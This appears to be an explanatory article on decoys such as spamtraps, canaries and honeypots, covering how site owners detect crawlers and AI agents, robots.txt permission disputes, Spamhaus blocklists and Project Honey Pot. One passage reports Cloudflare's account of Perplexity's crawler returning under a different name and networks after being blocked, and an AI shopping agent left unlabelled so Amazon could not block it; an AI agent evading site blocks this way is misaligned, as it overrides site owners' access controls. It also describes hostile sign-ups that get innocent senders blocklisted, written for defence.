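# Spamtraps and other decoys for detecting unauthorised AI agents online

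## What a decoy can and cannot show

In computer security, a decoy is an address, link, page, post, credential or account that someone plants where legitimate visitors have no reason to interact with it. Any interaction is therefore evidence about the visitor. Security staff have long used decoys against human intruders, and anti-spam groups use them against bulk mailers. Website owners now also plant them for automated visitors. Some of these visitors collect text for AI companies, and some run on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

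The reasoning hardly depends on the technology. Map-making companies have reportedly drawn invented roads on their maps, since a rival's map with the same road is almost certainly a copy. Symantec's *Honeytokens* (2003), which mentions the map story, also describes a hospital that adds a medical record for a patient called "John F. Kennedy" to its database. Hundreds of staff may use that database, and it is hard to work out who should be allowed to open which real record. The invented record avoids this problem because the patient doesn't exist and nobody's job requires opening it. An employee who does open it was most likely browsing.

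A hit, meaning a recorded contact with a decoy, is evidence of unauthorised activity but not proof. Spitzner (2003), in *Honeypots*, an early guide to the method, reasons that a resource with no authorised activity should in theory see no traffic, so any contact is "most likely unauthorized or malicious". In practice, people also reach decoys by mistake, such as the confused employee in Symantec's example who opens the wrong file. How strongly a hit suggests an intruder also depends on how rare intruders are among all visitors. A decoy records only those who touch it, a weakness Spitzner calls "limited view", so a month without hits may mean either that no intruder visited the site or that every intruder missed the decoy.

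### Terms

A spamtrap is an email address that its owner monitors but nobody uses for correspondence. Suppose a bakery hides such an address in its website's source code and gives it to nobody. If an advertisement for printer ink arrives there, the sender either scraped the page or bought a list from someone who had. *Spamtraps*, a guide from the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, draws this inference from "seeded" addresses. Other types of spamtrap support weaker inferences. For example, an address at a misspelt domain also receives real mail from people who mistype an address.

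A canary is a decoy with a unique mark, so its owner can tell when someone uses the mark or when it turns up elsewhere. A company that suspects someone of reading its executives' email can plant a fake message in each mailbox, each with a different login for a finance server. If someone tries one of the logins, the company knows which mailbox was read. The finance server is a honeypot, an entire decoy system set up to record whoever interacts with it. AI developers also build simulated honeypots to test how their own models behave, but the decoys discussed here are on live systems, where their owners do not know who will find them.

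A crawler is a program that fetches web pages in bulk by following links. Search engines use crawlers to find the pages they list. A harvester collects addresses or content from pages, like the program that found the bakery's hidden address. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses the next action. For example, an agent told to book a table opens a restaurant's site, reads the page and decides which box to fill in. If it does this because a particular person asked, it is a user-directed agent. The operator is the person or organisation that runs a crawler or agent.

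Real traffic does not always fit these terms neatly. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) separates crawling for training data, fetching a page to answer a chatbot user's question, and visits by agents that browse and interact with pages. Fetching for a chatbot user is hard to classify because a person wanted the page and a language model may have picked it, but the program that visits the site can be a plain downloader that never clicks anything.

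### Five claims that one hit may have to support

People who publish a hit usually want it to show more than that somebody came. The claims are worth keeping apart:

1. Something touched the decoy.
2. The visitor was automated.
3. A language model was driving it.
4. It had no permission.
5. It belonged to a named operator.

Suppose the owner of a recipe site puts up a page at /pantry/ with no visible link to it and forbids it in robots.txt, the public file that states which automated visitors may fetch which pages. Her server later logs a request for /pantry/ that carries the name GPTBot, which OpenAI gives to the crawler that gathers training material for its models.

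The log entry shows that something fetched the page, but not that a program did. Anyone can read robots.txt, and *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues), the standard for the file, warns that listing a path there makes it discoverable. A curious reader could have found the address there and typed it in. If the same visitor fetched forty other pages within two seconds, the owner has evidence of automation.

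She still has no evidence that the visitor used a language model. A ten-line script that downloads pages would leave the same trace. So would the genuine GPTBot, which Fayolle and colleagues class with simple scrapers because the pages it collects may later train a model, but no model is needed to choose them. An AI company's name in a log is therefore poor evidence that an AI agent visited. To identify agents, the same researchers built decoy websites and counted a visit as successful only if the visitor filled in a three-field form and sent back both a dynamically generated page identifier and the cookie from its first request. A script that only downloads pages fails that test. A conventional script that controls a real browser could in principle pass it, so the researchers also compared technical traits of the connection, the request headers and the browser. Those traits distinguished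 all six agents they tested from people and from one another. *FP-Agent* (2026) found browser traits less useful where several agents shared them, and told its seven agents apart by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. In both studies the experimenters had chosen the agents beforehand, whereas the recipe site's owner has only one log entry from an unknown visitor.

No measurement of the visitor can settle whether it had permission. Her robots.txt forbids the page to GPTBot. If the request had come from ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, the answer would be less clear, because OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to visits initiated by a user. The same company's request for the same page can therefore be forbidden or arguably allowed, depending on the purpose of the request.

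A program gives its name in a line of text called the user-agent header, which any other program can copy. If a visitor to the recipe site calls itself GPTBot, the owner can compare its network address with the list that OpenAI publishes for GPTBot. Google offers a similar check for its crawlers, using the header, the network address and the host name registered for that address. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, states that an address on its list indicates one of its crawlers. If the visitor's address is on no such list, somebody probably copied GPTBot's name.

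These checks are much better at confirming that an operator was responsible than at ruling one out. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), Cloudflare, a company that many websites use for hosting and security, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler. Cloudflare said the crawler first arrived under its declared name and, after it was blocked, came back with a different user-agent header and from different networks. Under a newer scheme, Web Bot Auth, operators sign their agents' requests cryptographically, and Cloudflare Radar lists a directory of signing keys for Perplexity's user-directed fetcher. A valid signature is much harder to fake than a name, but an operator that wants to hide can leave it off.

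The claims do not form a strict ladder, either. A request from a verified ChatGPT-User address settles the operator and leaves permission in dispute.

### Where permission comes from

Permission on the web comes from several sources, and no single authority ranks them. Robots.txt, which Martijn Koster proposed in 1994, is the oldest source written for machines. Under the 2022 standard, a crawler that has downloaded the file must follow its rules. If the file is missing, the crawler may access everything, but if there is a server error, it must assume a complete ban. The standard binds only those who choose to follow it, and Koster and colleagues state in it that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

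The standard also uses the word "crawlers", and AI companies disagree about whether a program that fetches one page for one person is a crawler. Google writes that its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules". These include Google-Agent, which navigates the web and performs actions at a user's request. Anthropic, by contrast, lets sites use robots.txt to block Claude-User, which fetches pages for people who ask Claude questions. The disagreement affects how bypass statistics should be read, because TollBit, a firm that tracks bot traffic, counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports that, by this count, ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had explicitly listed it, in the first half of 2026. OpenAI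 could accept that figure and still deny that any rule applied to the requests.

Terms of service are a contract, and they may forbid what robots.txt leaves open. In LinkedIn's case against hiQ Labs, a company that scraped public profiles from the professional network, a US appeals court held that scraping public data is not access "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. The trial court later found that hiQ had still broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, argue that robots.txt can itself create a contract. On their theory, the site owner makes an offer by posting the file, and the operator accepts by sending a robot to read it and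 then take the content. The extra traffic serves as consideration, the value exchanged under a contract. They concede that only litigation can make this certain.

Access blocks, such as passwords, CAPTCHA puzzles and refused network addresses, differ from both because they stop a visitor who does nothing to get round them. American courts have given this difference considerable weight. The publisher Ziff Davis argued in a suit against OpenAI that ignoring robots.txt circumvents a technical barrier around copyrighted work. The judge, Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed that claim, comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign (quoted in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding*, on Eric Goldman's blog), and refused to let the publisher replead it with new allegations about industry practice. So a hit on an openly reachable page that only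 robots.txt forbids shows that a visitor ignored an instruction, while a hit on a decoy behind a login shows that it got past an access block.

A site owner can privately license a robot to visit pages that the public robots.txt forbids. According to Google, its AdsBot ignores the robots.txt rules addressed to all robots, and does so with the ad publisher's permission. An advertiser who found AdsBot on a decoy page forbidden by those rules would have detected an authorised robot. Silence can also amount to a licence. Chang and He read the American case *Field v. Google* as implying that an owner who wants to rule out such a licence needs a robots.txt that says so.

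When an agent acts for a user, both the site and the user can give it permission. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that shops on Amazon with the user's permission. It sends screenshots of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, lifted an injunction against Perplexity, holding that it was the user who "accessed" Amazon, through the user's own browser. The court left that ruling in place the following month, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

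The ruling is narrower than it sounds. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), from another law firm, notes that the court did not decide the question of authorisation and left open what happens when a developer controls its agent more closely. Amazon may still enforce its terms of service. But the ruling already makes it harder for anyone who runs decoys to say who operated an agent. A hit from such an agent comes from a customer's computer, perhaps inside the customer's own account, so the operator could plausibly be either the customer or the developer.

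### Watching for access and watching for later use

Some decoys record access, such as a fetch of a hidden page or a login to a fake server. The record appears immediately and includes a time, a network address and headers. It does not show what happened to the material afterwards, and a crawler may have fetched the decoy page and discarded it.

Other decoys give a signal only when someone uses the material taken from them. The bakery's spamtrap reveals nothing until mail arrives, and an invented phrase on a web page reveals nothing until somebody repeats it. The owner then learns that the material was both taken and used, which an access log cannot show. It is harder to tell who took it, because the sender of the printer-ink advertisement may have bought the address from whoever harvested it. If every visitor receives a different address or phrase, the owner can trace the copy that resurfaces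 to one visit.

The distinction between access and use matters more now that site owners are starting to grant permission for each separately. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic began to recognise a machine-readable signal for "no AI training", which expresses a site owner's preference about use. A site could allow fetching but refuse training. An access decoy would then record only permitted behaviour, and any breach would happen later, where the decoy could not detect it.

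### Harvesting and posting

Some agents harvest content from a site, while others post comments, reviews or private messages there, or create accounts. A hidden page can catch a harvester but will miss an agent that only writes replies under popular posts. That agent might instead fill in a form field that human readers can't see, or answer a decoy account that no real person would bother with.

A posting agent leaves more evidence, since its text and account stay available for study. The rules on posting come mostly from a platform's terms and account controls, because robots.txt can allow or disallow access to addresses on a site but cannot specify who may comment. Courts have sometimes treated posting and collecting data differently under the American anti-hacking law. In two cases compared by Ropes & Gray, the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to go out on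 Facebook, while a California trial court declined to hold BrandTotal liable for a browser extension that passively collected data already sent to the user's computer.

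## Email spamtraps and the blocklists built on them

Anti-spam organisations need spamtraps because a receiving mail server can't see how a sender obtained an address. The server has no access to the sender's sign-up records, as the marketing trade publication PPC Land explains. A shop that asked every customer for permission may send mail that looks much the same as mail from a shop that bought a million addresses. If either shop writes to an address that no customer could have supplied, the message is evidence about the rest of its list. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how the address became a trap.

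### What each type of trap implies

Spamhaus calls an address a pristine trap if it receives mail even though its owner has never given it to a user or shown it on a website. Some pristine traps are at domains that accept mail to any name. A spammer may reach one by trying common names at a domain, or a list seller may have invented it to make a list longer. Harvesters also create such addresses by accident. M3AAWG's *Best Current Practices For Building and Operating a Spamtrap* (2016), a guide from an industry group against email abuse, mentions harvesters that cut off part of a real address or mistake a Message-ID, a code in an email's header, for an address. Word to the Wise's *What Spamtraps Tell Us*, by an email consultant, describes a sales mailer who wrote to "laura-atkins" at the consultant's own domain, an address that had never received a message before. The consultant thinks the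 sender made it up, since no other spam arrives there, but adds that people also sell such addresses.

The bakery's hidden address is a seeded trap, so a hit on it points to harvesting. Farsight, a security company that advises trap operators, tells them not to be discouraged if a new seed takes several months to attract spam. Many guides, including M3AAWG's *Help! I Hit a Spam Trap!* (2023), classify seeded addresses as pristine, which is why senders often hear that a "pristine" hit means harvesting. Under either name, nobody used the address to ask for mail, so a hit is strong evidence that the sender harvested, guessed or bought it.

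A typo-domain trap is a misspelling of a popular mail domain, such as "homail" for "hotmail", that someone registers to collect the mail sent to it. A trap address can end up on a shop's list when a customer mistypes her address in a web form or a clerk misreads her handwriting. The shop had a real person's permission, and its only mistake was not checking the address. Word to the Wise takes typo hits as a sign that a sender is mostly collecting addresses through sign-up forms, which counts partly in the shop's favour. Spamhaus notes that operators generally give these traps less weight.

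Dead-address and dead-domain traps, which marketers call "recycled", once belonged to real users. An internet provider closes a mailbox, rejects all mail to it for a period, often 12 months or more, and then reactivates it as a trap. For a dead-domain trap, the operator buys an expired domain. The sender may have held the address legitimately for years because its former owner signed up. A hit suggests that the sender ignored the rejections or started mailing an old list again. *Spamtraps Aren't a Hygiene Problem*, written by Jalonen for the trap operator Koli-Lõks, adds that a company may record an address as dead and then lose the record when it moves its data to another system. Bought lists contain recycled addresses too, so a hit alone doesn't show whether the sender bought a list or failed to maintain its own.

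This inference depends on how clearly the sender was warned. M3AAWG recommends at least 12 consecutive months of explicit "no such user" replies. Some operators instead leave an expired domain without a working mail server for a while. M3AAWG considers this a weaker warning because senders are less likely to conclude that the address is dead.

Live traps only loosely fit the definition of a spamtrap, because a real person uses the address for real mail and treats only the unsolicited messages as evidence. Spamhaus includes in this category the contact addresses in public domain registration records and role addresses such as "postmaster" and "abuse", which harvesters often collect and which almost never belong on a marketing list. Farsight warns operators never to use role addresses in traps that affect a sender's reputation, because domain registrars send legitimate renewal reminders to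 them and would end up on a blocklist. A message to a live trap therefore shows very little until somebody judges whether the owner wanted it.

### From a trap to a rejected message

Suppose the bakery passes its trap's mail to Spamhaus, which accepts trap data from anyone who maintains spamtraps. A company that sells printer ink sends its advertisement from a server at IP address 192.0.2.25. The trap's server records that address from the connection because spammers often forge the routing information inside a message.

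A trap may accept a message or reject it as though the address didn't exist. In its 2013 article *Problems seen in transactional messages*, Spamhaus explains that some of its traps reject all mail and still collect data about each attempt, although senders often assume that traps accept everything. Rejecting mail also helps identify senders who are evidently not reading their error logs, because they keep writing to an address after repeated refusals.

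Spamhaus extracts the links, reply-to addresses and attachments from trap mail, along with any email addresses in the text. It also uses expert analysis and information from partners, including internet providers and law enforcement. If the evidence meets its criteria, which it does not publish in full, Spamhaus adds 192.0.2.25 to a blocklist.

Other mail servers consult the blocklist through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into network addresses. If the ink seller next writes to a dentist, the dentist's mail server reverses the four numbers in the sending server's network address, adds the blocklist's domain name, and looks up the result, which begins 25.2.0.192. If the ink seller's server isn't listed, the reply is that no such name exists. Otherwise, it is a dummy network address that encodes the reason for the listing. On Spamhaus's main combined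 list, 127.0.0.2 stands for a spam source and 127.0.0.4 for a machine infected with malware. The dentist's server can then refuse the message before receiving its text, and the ink seller gets a bounce message, which often names the blocklist.

In *HADES Attack*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used those bounce messages to measure how widely mail servers rely on blocklists. They searched 190 million bounces that Coremail, a large Chinese email provider, had received over 15 months. Mail servers for 307,244 domains named a blocklist as the reason for a rejection, and over 90% of these domains used Spamhaus. Of the 100 domains that received the most mail from Coremail, 53 used a blocklist. The true counts are higher, because some servers reject mail without naming the list.

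A blocklist entry applies to the server that sent the message, so it blocks the ink seller's invoices and password resets along with its advertisements. It also blocks mail from any other companies that use the same server.

The number of trap hits an operator requires before listing a server matters because a listing has so many consequences. Spamhaus wrote in 2013 that it does not list a server over one-off "transactional" messages, such as receipts, sent to a few traps. It objects when the messages persist, especially in high volume, or turn into marketing. In one of its cases, a shop sent an electronic receipt to a trap on 19 August 2011, probably because someone had given a wrong address at the till. Three days later the shop sent a welcome message with a discount, and advertisements followed until late September. They began again nine months later, after the shop had moved to another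 email service provider. The receipt alone could have been an honest mistake, but the trap rejected every message, so by the following summer the shop had ignored about a year of evidence that nobody used the address.

Li and colleagues found a much lower threshold in their own test. They set up a new mail server and sent three emails, one a minute, to a single domain whose mail went to Spamhaus's traps. Spamhaus added the server to its blocklist within about three minutes.

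The result bears on a long-running dispute over whether hitting a trap is enough to get a sender listed. According to PPC Land, many marketing advisers treat trap hits as the direct cause of a listing, whereas Spamhaus treats them as confirmation of a deeper problem with the sender's data. The test server existed only for the experiment and had no mailing list, so contact with a trap was apparently enough. That is hard to reconcile with Spamhaus's leniency over stray receipts, unless its practice has changed since 2013 or it gives established senders more benefit of the doubt. Li and colleagues doubt that a server's age matters much, since they also found many well-known providers' servers on blocklists.

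Spamhaus automatically removed the test server from its blocklist after about seven days, and other operators took between three and 30 days. Most operators consider requests for early removal, though a few charge for it, sometimes as much as $500.

### Why operators keep trap addresses secret

Spamhaus never tells senders which trap they hit, because the addresses are part of its filtering method and a sender who learns one usually just deletes it from the mailing list. The sender would then go on mailing all the real people whose addresses came from the same harvest, and the trap would no longer record the mail.

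Exposing a spamtrap also makes it less useful to everyone else. In *Spamtraps: Keeping it Confidential* (2015), written for Farsight, Kelly Molloy reports that the amount and type of mail an address receives can change dramatically once senders know it is a trap. Molloy advises operators to expect every trap to be discovered eventually and to have replacements ready. M3AAWG is concerned about sabotage, because anyone who knows a trap address can feed the operator false information and harm an innocent sender.

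Operators can still give a listed sender useful information. M3AAWG suggests sharing the approximate time of the messages, their subject lines, a rough count and the kind of trap, for example whether the address had expired or looked like a typing error. Operators need to be careful with these details because many marketing emails carry a hidden code for each recipient, and sometimes the exact time of arrival is enough for a sender to work out which address was the trap. Word to the Wise often gets the type of trap from Spamhaus when helping a client. That is usually the detail that helps fix the problem, because an expired address suggests checking the company's bounce records, while a misspelt one suggests checking its web form.

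Keeping spamtraps secret is harder to justify when a sender is listed by mistake. The sender can't inspect the hit and, PPC Land notes, can't appeal on the merits. A shop may suspect that someone maliciously entered a trap address in its newsletter form, but it can't find out which address is the trap. The addresses are also less secret than operators would like. Li and colleagues identified 140,449 domains that directed mail to Spamhaus's traps.

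### Innocent mail that reaches a trap

The most familiar error is mistyping an address, which people do when writing to friends as well as when filling in forms as customers. Li and colleagues found that Coremail's customers tried to send 187,990 emails to Spamhaus traps in 15 months, and note that many trap domains are misspellings of popular ones. These emails were a small share of Coremail's traffic, and some may have been spam, but an email provider can't easily prevent such hits because it doesn't know which domains are traps.

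Recycled addresses receive legitimate mail long after their owners have gone. The sender of a weekly newsletter will learn from twelve months of rejections that an address is dead, but a sender that writes once every few years will not. M3AAWG's examples are election mailings, which may be four years apart; alerts to emergency workers; and court-ordered product recall notices, which can arrive a decade after an address has expired. In M3AAWG's view, the probability that a message to such an address is legitimate never falls to zero. Conversely, if an operator lets a trap domain lapse, the domain's next owner receives its spam.

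Bounces can implicate a server that hasn't sent spam. Suppose a spammer puts the bakery's trap address in the "from" line of an advertisement and sends it to a mailbox that doesn't exist. The receiving server returns the message to the trap, which records a hit from that server even though it was only reporting a failed delivery. Operators can filter out most of these hits because a proper bounce has an empty return address. But many servers format their bounces incorrectly, and some spammers leave the return address empty so that their mail looks like a bounce.

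Forgery can also harm a domain's owner, because some blocklists list domain names as well as server addresses. When Li and colleagues sent spamtraps mail that falsely named their own domains as the sender, three blocklists, including Spamhaus's, listed those domains, even though the messages had failed the standard checks of whether a server may send mail for a domain. The traps had recorded the messages correctly, but the blocklists attributed them to the wrong party.

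In a hostile sign-up, someone deliberately enters a trap address in a legitimate company's form. The company then mails the trap in good faith, and its server may end up on a blocklist. Li and colleagues showed that an attacker could use newsletters or password-reset messages in this way to get an innocent organisation's mail blocked. They tested this on their own servers and got them listed by 14 of the 29 blocklist operators they studied. Five of the 14 acknowledged the problem, but two of those five said the cost made it difficult to fix.

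The standard remedy for both mistyped and hostile sign-ups is confirmed opt-in. The company sends one message to the new address and adds it to the list only if the recipient clicks a link in the message. Trap operators shouldn't click the link, so their trap addresses should stay off the list. For this to work, they must also not penalise senders for the confirmation request itself, and M3AAWG tells them to ignore such requests. It also tells them not to open links in ordinary spam, since a click could be mistaken for consent. According to PPC Land, however, Spamhaus acknowledged in 2023 that pristine traps may follow links when researchers are checking whether a message is malicious.

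Word to the Wise doesn't think every list needs full confirmed opt-in, as long as the company has some way of knowing that the person who typed the address owns it. Forms can also ask people to correct an invalid address immediately, and a CAPTCHA can stop automated sign-ups. Neither helps with an address that was valid when its owner entered it but later stopped working. Companies can deal with these by no longer writing to addresses that reject mail, and Spamhaus thinks three rejections should be the limit. None of this fully protects a company from a determined attacker, since Li and colleagues describe ways round confirmation, and password resets don't depend on a mailing list.

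Trap operators can reduce errors too. Li and colleagues recommend that they examine samples of the mail, check for forged senders, look for hits on several traps before listing a server, and take care with misspelt domains. To check whether spammers are guessing addresses, an operator can use a catch-all account, which receives mail sent to any non-existent address on the same server. *CanaryTrap* (2020), a study that used decoy email addresses to detect data misuse by social network apps, included such an account. The account received no spam during the experiments, so spammers are unlikely to have reached the decoys by guessing.

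### How good the data from traps is

Researchers often judge a feed of abuse reports, such as the data from a trap network, by its coverage and its purity. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) assesses coverage by how much feeds overlap, and purity by how many of the listed domains actually host malicious content. It found limited overlap. In two of its comparisons, the shared entries made up 9% of one feed and 17% of another. On purity, it states that "all abuse feeds contain false positives". The feeds in that study reported malicious websites, so its figures don't transfer directly to spamtraps.

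In *Taster's choice* (2012), Pitsillidis, Kanich and colleagues compared spam feeds, partly out of concern for spam research itself. Pitsillidis writes in the dissertation *Spam Value Chain* that most studies of spam rely on such feeds, and discusses their limitations. Spam filters also depend on these feeds. In Virus Bulletin's *On the relevance of spam feeds* (2010), researchers at the security company BitDefender warn that a filter trained on too narrow a feed will miss spam, and one trained on a feed containing legitimate mail will perform poorly.

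M3AAWG cautions that even large traps can receive very different mail from one another, so size alone does not ensure good coverage. It also tells operators not to conclude much from a trap that gets fewer than 10,000 to 50,000 emails a day. The bakery's single address gets far fewer, so while it can show that one sender used a harvested address, it can't be used to estimate how common harvesting is.

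A trap's coverage can also decline while the trap works as before. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) used a spamtrap run by Dave Rand of the security company Trend Micro to help estimate how many computers belonged to botnets, networks of machines that criminals control remotely. By then spam had become a less important business for botnets. Symantec had reported that monthly spam fell from a peak of six trillion messages to just under one trillion by 2012. Fewer hits on the spamtrap could therefore mean that fewer computers were infected, or that just as many were infected but were being used for something other than spam.

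Li and colleagues recently monitored 50,987 outgoing mail servers belonging to popular email providers and websites for two months. About 77% appeared on at least one blocklist, and 17% appeared on Spamhaus's. The study measured the blocklists as a whole, not the effect of spamtraps alone. Spammers send mail through large providers, so some of the listings were surely deserved and the percentages are not error rates. But many people share those servers, so even a deserved listing can block mail from customers who never wrote to a spamtrap.

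## Project Honey Pot and the address made for one visitor

Every visitor to the bakery's website gets the same hidden address in the source code, so when the advertisement for printer ink arrives, the bakery knows that somebody harvested the address but can't tell which visitor did. Project Honey Pot, a network of decoy pages that the anti-spam company Unspam Technologies started in 2004, solves this problem by making a new address for each visitor.

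### From a hidden page to a piece of spam

Suppose the bakery's owner joins the project and follows the steps that Langheinrich (2008), a co-founder of Unspam, describes. The owner installs a script that produces the decoy page, then links to it from her ordinary pages. She hides the links so customers don't notice them, but a program that follows every link in the source code will reach the decoy.

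On 3 March a crawler at the network address 198.51.100.7 follows one of the links. The project's central server creates a new email address and stores it with the crawler's network address, the date and the time. The script puts the email address in the page, hidden from human readers. Another crawler that requests the page a minute later gets a different email address. According to Project Honey Pot's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the page also carries legal text forbidding certain malicious behaviour, and the wording varies from site to site so that harvesters can't easily recognise it.

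In April, a message arrives at the address the crawler collected on 3 March. It goes straight to the project's mail server, which records the machine that delivered it. The project looks up the address and finds the crawler's visit. It now knows which machine collected the address, which machine delivered the message, and the date of each event.

Harvesters could discard all the traps if the addresses shared one domain, so members also donate mail domains. A member changes the DNS settings of a subdomain, such as "catchem.example.com", so that its mail goes to the project's servers. Mail to the member's main domain is unaffected. Project Honey Pot asks for subdomains that have never handled mail, because a message to a previously used one might be explained by old correspondence. It accepts at most five subdomains per domain to avoid creating a pattern. People who can't install software on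 their site can add a hidden link to another member's decoy page.

*HoneySpam* (Andreolini, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2005), a rival design from the same period, didn't need a central record. It built each trap address from the crawler's network address and the time of its request. Anyone, including the spammer, can decode such an address, whereas Project Honey Pot's ordinary-looking names can't be traced to a visit without the project's records. HoneySpam also tried to waste harvesters' time with an endless maze of linked pages, and used robots.txt to keep out crawlers that obey it, such as Google's.

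### The billionth message

On 9 December 2009 Project Honey Pot received its billionth message, a phishing email posing as a notice from the US tax authority. The project's *1 Billion Spammers Served* (2009) traces the email's route. A bot in India, at 122.167.68.1, delivered it. A bot is a computer that a spammer controls through a virus, usually without the owner's knowledge. A different machine, at 74.53.249.34, had harvested the trap address more than two years earlier, on 4 November 2007. Addresses from the same harvester had attracted 53,022,293 other messages, about one in nineteen of all the messages the project had received.

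An ordinary spamtrap would have exposed only the computer in India. Blocking that computer would have achieved little, because spammers have many others to use.

Project Honey Pot argues that the harvesting machine is also a better guide to the spammer's location than the sending machine. A spammer can easily have a million infected computers send one message each. But if a million computers crawled the web without central direction, they would keep fetching the same popular pages, so harvesting tends to run on fewer, more permanent machines. *Understanding How Spammers Steal Your E-Mail Address* (Prince, Dahl and colleagues, 2005) analysed the project's first six months of data. Two of its authors, Matthew Prince and Lee Holloway, later co-founded Cloudflare. Later researchers drew on the analysis to argue that spammers try less hard to hide when harvesting addresses than when sending spam.

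Xu, Kliger and colleagues (2013), in *Revealing Social Networks of Spammers Through Spectral Clustering*, took up this idea and sorted the project's spam by harvester instead of by sending machine. They also used the traps to identify phishing. A trap address has no PayPal account, so any message sent to it about one must be fraudulent. For 77% of harvesters, at most a tenth of the resulting mail was phishing, and for another 14% at least nine-tenths was. The other 9% fell in between. Most harvesters should have shown a similar mixture of phishing and other spam if their addresses had gone into one common pool, so knowing the harvester does seem to help predict who ends up with the addresses.

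### The wait between harvest and spam

Because the project knows when it issued each address, it can measure how long spammers wait before using one. Project Honey Pot put the average time from harvest to first message at almost 50 days in 2004 and just under 22 days in 2009. These averages combine two kinds of spammer. Those selling products such as fake medicines spent about a month gathering addresses and then wrote to each one several times a week. Phishers and other fraudsters usually wrote almost at once and then discarded the address. The project attributes most of the fall in the average to the growth of fraud.

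Other figures for the delay vary widely. In early 2008 Langheinrich put the average at "nearly a week", although the project's averages for 2007 and 2008 were more than three times as long. The project's statistics page for April 2026 gives 19 days, 11 hours and 49 minutes, but Marmorstein quoted the same figure in *E-mail trends in 2010*, so it is probably about 16 years old.

Studies outside the project disagree about how reliably a published address attracts spam. Lubia, Yuksel and colleagues, who posted dedicated addresses to learn where spammers find them, reported that putting an address on a public web page brought "immediate and high-volume spam". Kokkodis, Faloutsos and Markopoulou (2011), in *Network-level characteristics of spamming*, found that only 34% of the addresses they publicised received any spam. The bakery's owner can therefore learn very little from a month without spam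 about whether someone has harvested her page.

### Turning harvesters away

The project shares its records through http:BL, a lookup service like the mail blocklists but for website visitors. The bakery's website can use it to turn away known harvesters before they collect an address.

The lookup works through DNS, as it does for a mail blocklist, except that the bakery's server also puts the owner's access key in the name it looks up. For a visitor on record, the reply is a dummy network address such as 127.1.9.3, in which the last three numbers carry the information:

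- The 1 means that the project last recorded this visitor one day ago.
- The 9 is a threat score, on a scale from 0 to 255. It depends on such things as how many decoy pages the visitor has reached and how much spam followed.
- The 3 is the type of visitor. Suspicious visitors count as 1, harvesters as 2 and comment spammers, which post advertisements on blogs and forums, as 4. The service adds the numbers together, so 3 means both suspicious and a harvester. Search engines have the value 0.

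The bakery's owner decides what to do with the answer. Langheinrich gives sample rules that stop a comment spammer from posting, or that serve a harvester the normal page with the email addresses replaced. The owner can use rules like these instead of blocking the visitor outright, which is useful when the evidence is weak.

The service is weakest for visitors that are only "suspicious". The project can't call a visitor a harvester until spam arrives, which may take weeks. Until then, it may label a visitor suspicious for reaching several decoy pages and ignoring robots.txt. Project Honey Pot warns that suspicious visitors with low scores are often harmless robots, and recommends hiding email addresses from them or showing them a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them. It also warns that a visitor with no record may still be malicious. The service can't help with visitors who use IPv6, the newer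 and longer form of network address, because the project doesn't support it.

On 22 April 2026, Project Honey Pot counted 527,456,245 trap addresses, 913,636 harvesters and 109,089,157 machines that had sent spam, or about 119 sending machines for each harvester. The traps had received 3,855,091,912 messages. Most of this activity is old. Only 2,112 harvesters were active in the week of the count, and the traps received 687,809 messages that week, compared with about 10 million a week in Marmorstein's slides. Fewer people may be harvesting addresses now, or their programs may now avoid these pages, but the totals don't show which.

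### Harvesters, botnet owners and spammers

The project's records link the harvesting of an address to a message sent to it, but they don't show whether the same person was behind both. *The Harvester, the Botmaster, and the Spammer* (Stringhini, Hohlfeld and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment designed to find out. The experiment reused a method from *Longtime behavior of harvesting spam bots* (Hohlfeld, Graf and Ciucu, 2012). Like Project Honey Pot, this method gives out unique addresses and logs each page request.

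The researchers planted addresses on nine little-known web pages, including a private blog, a gaming site and a mail archive. Each page contained six trap addresses in different forms: a clickable link, plain text, "user [at] domain", JavaScript, a hidden form field and a source-code comment. Many of the addresses were random strings of ten characters, which a spammer is very unlikely to guess. The same mail server received 115 messages to names the researchers had never published, such as "info" and "sales", which suggests that spammers do guess common names.

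Between December 2012 and May 2013 the traps received 2,197 spam messages. Visitors at 75 network addresses had collected the traps, some as early as 2010. The researchers grouped these visitors into nine harvesters by their networks and the software names they announced. The number of machines a harvester used was a poor guide to how many traps it collected. One harvester used 56 network addresses on German home connections and collected 60 traps, while another, which the researchers call D, used three addresses and collected 415.

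To identify the senders, the researchers examined the commands each machine used to deliver mail. Programs use these commands slightly differently, so the researchers could match many senders to known botnets, such as Cutwail and Lethic, or to ordinary mail-server software. They then grouped the messages into campaigns by shared features, such as subject lines and advertised domains, and assumed that one spammer ran each campaign.

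Several apparently separate spammers wrote to addresses that D had collected, which suggests that D sold its list. Only one spammer used the list from another harvester, H. The harvester and that spammer's mail server were both in Spain, so the same person may well have run both. The researchers concluded that spammers generally buy their lists from professional harvesters and rent a single botnet.

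I would expect a delay to help here, since a spammer who harvests for himself can write immediately while a sale takes time.

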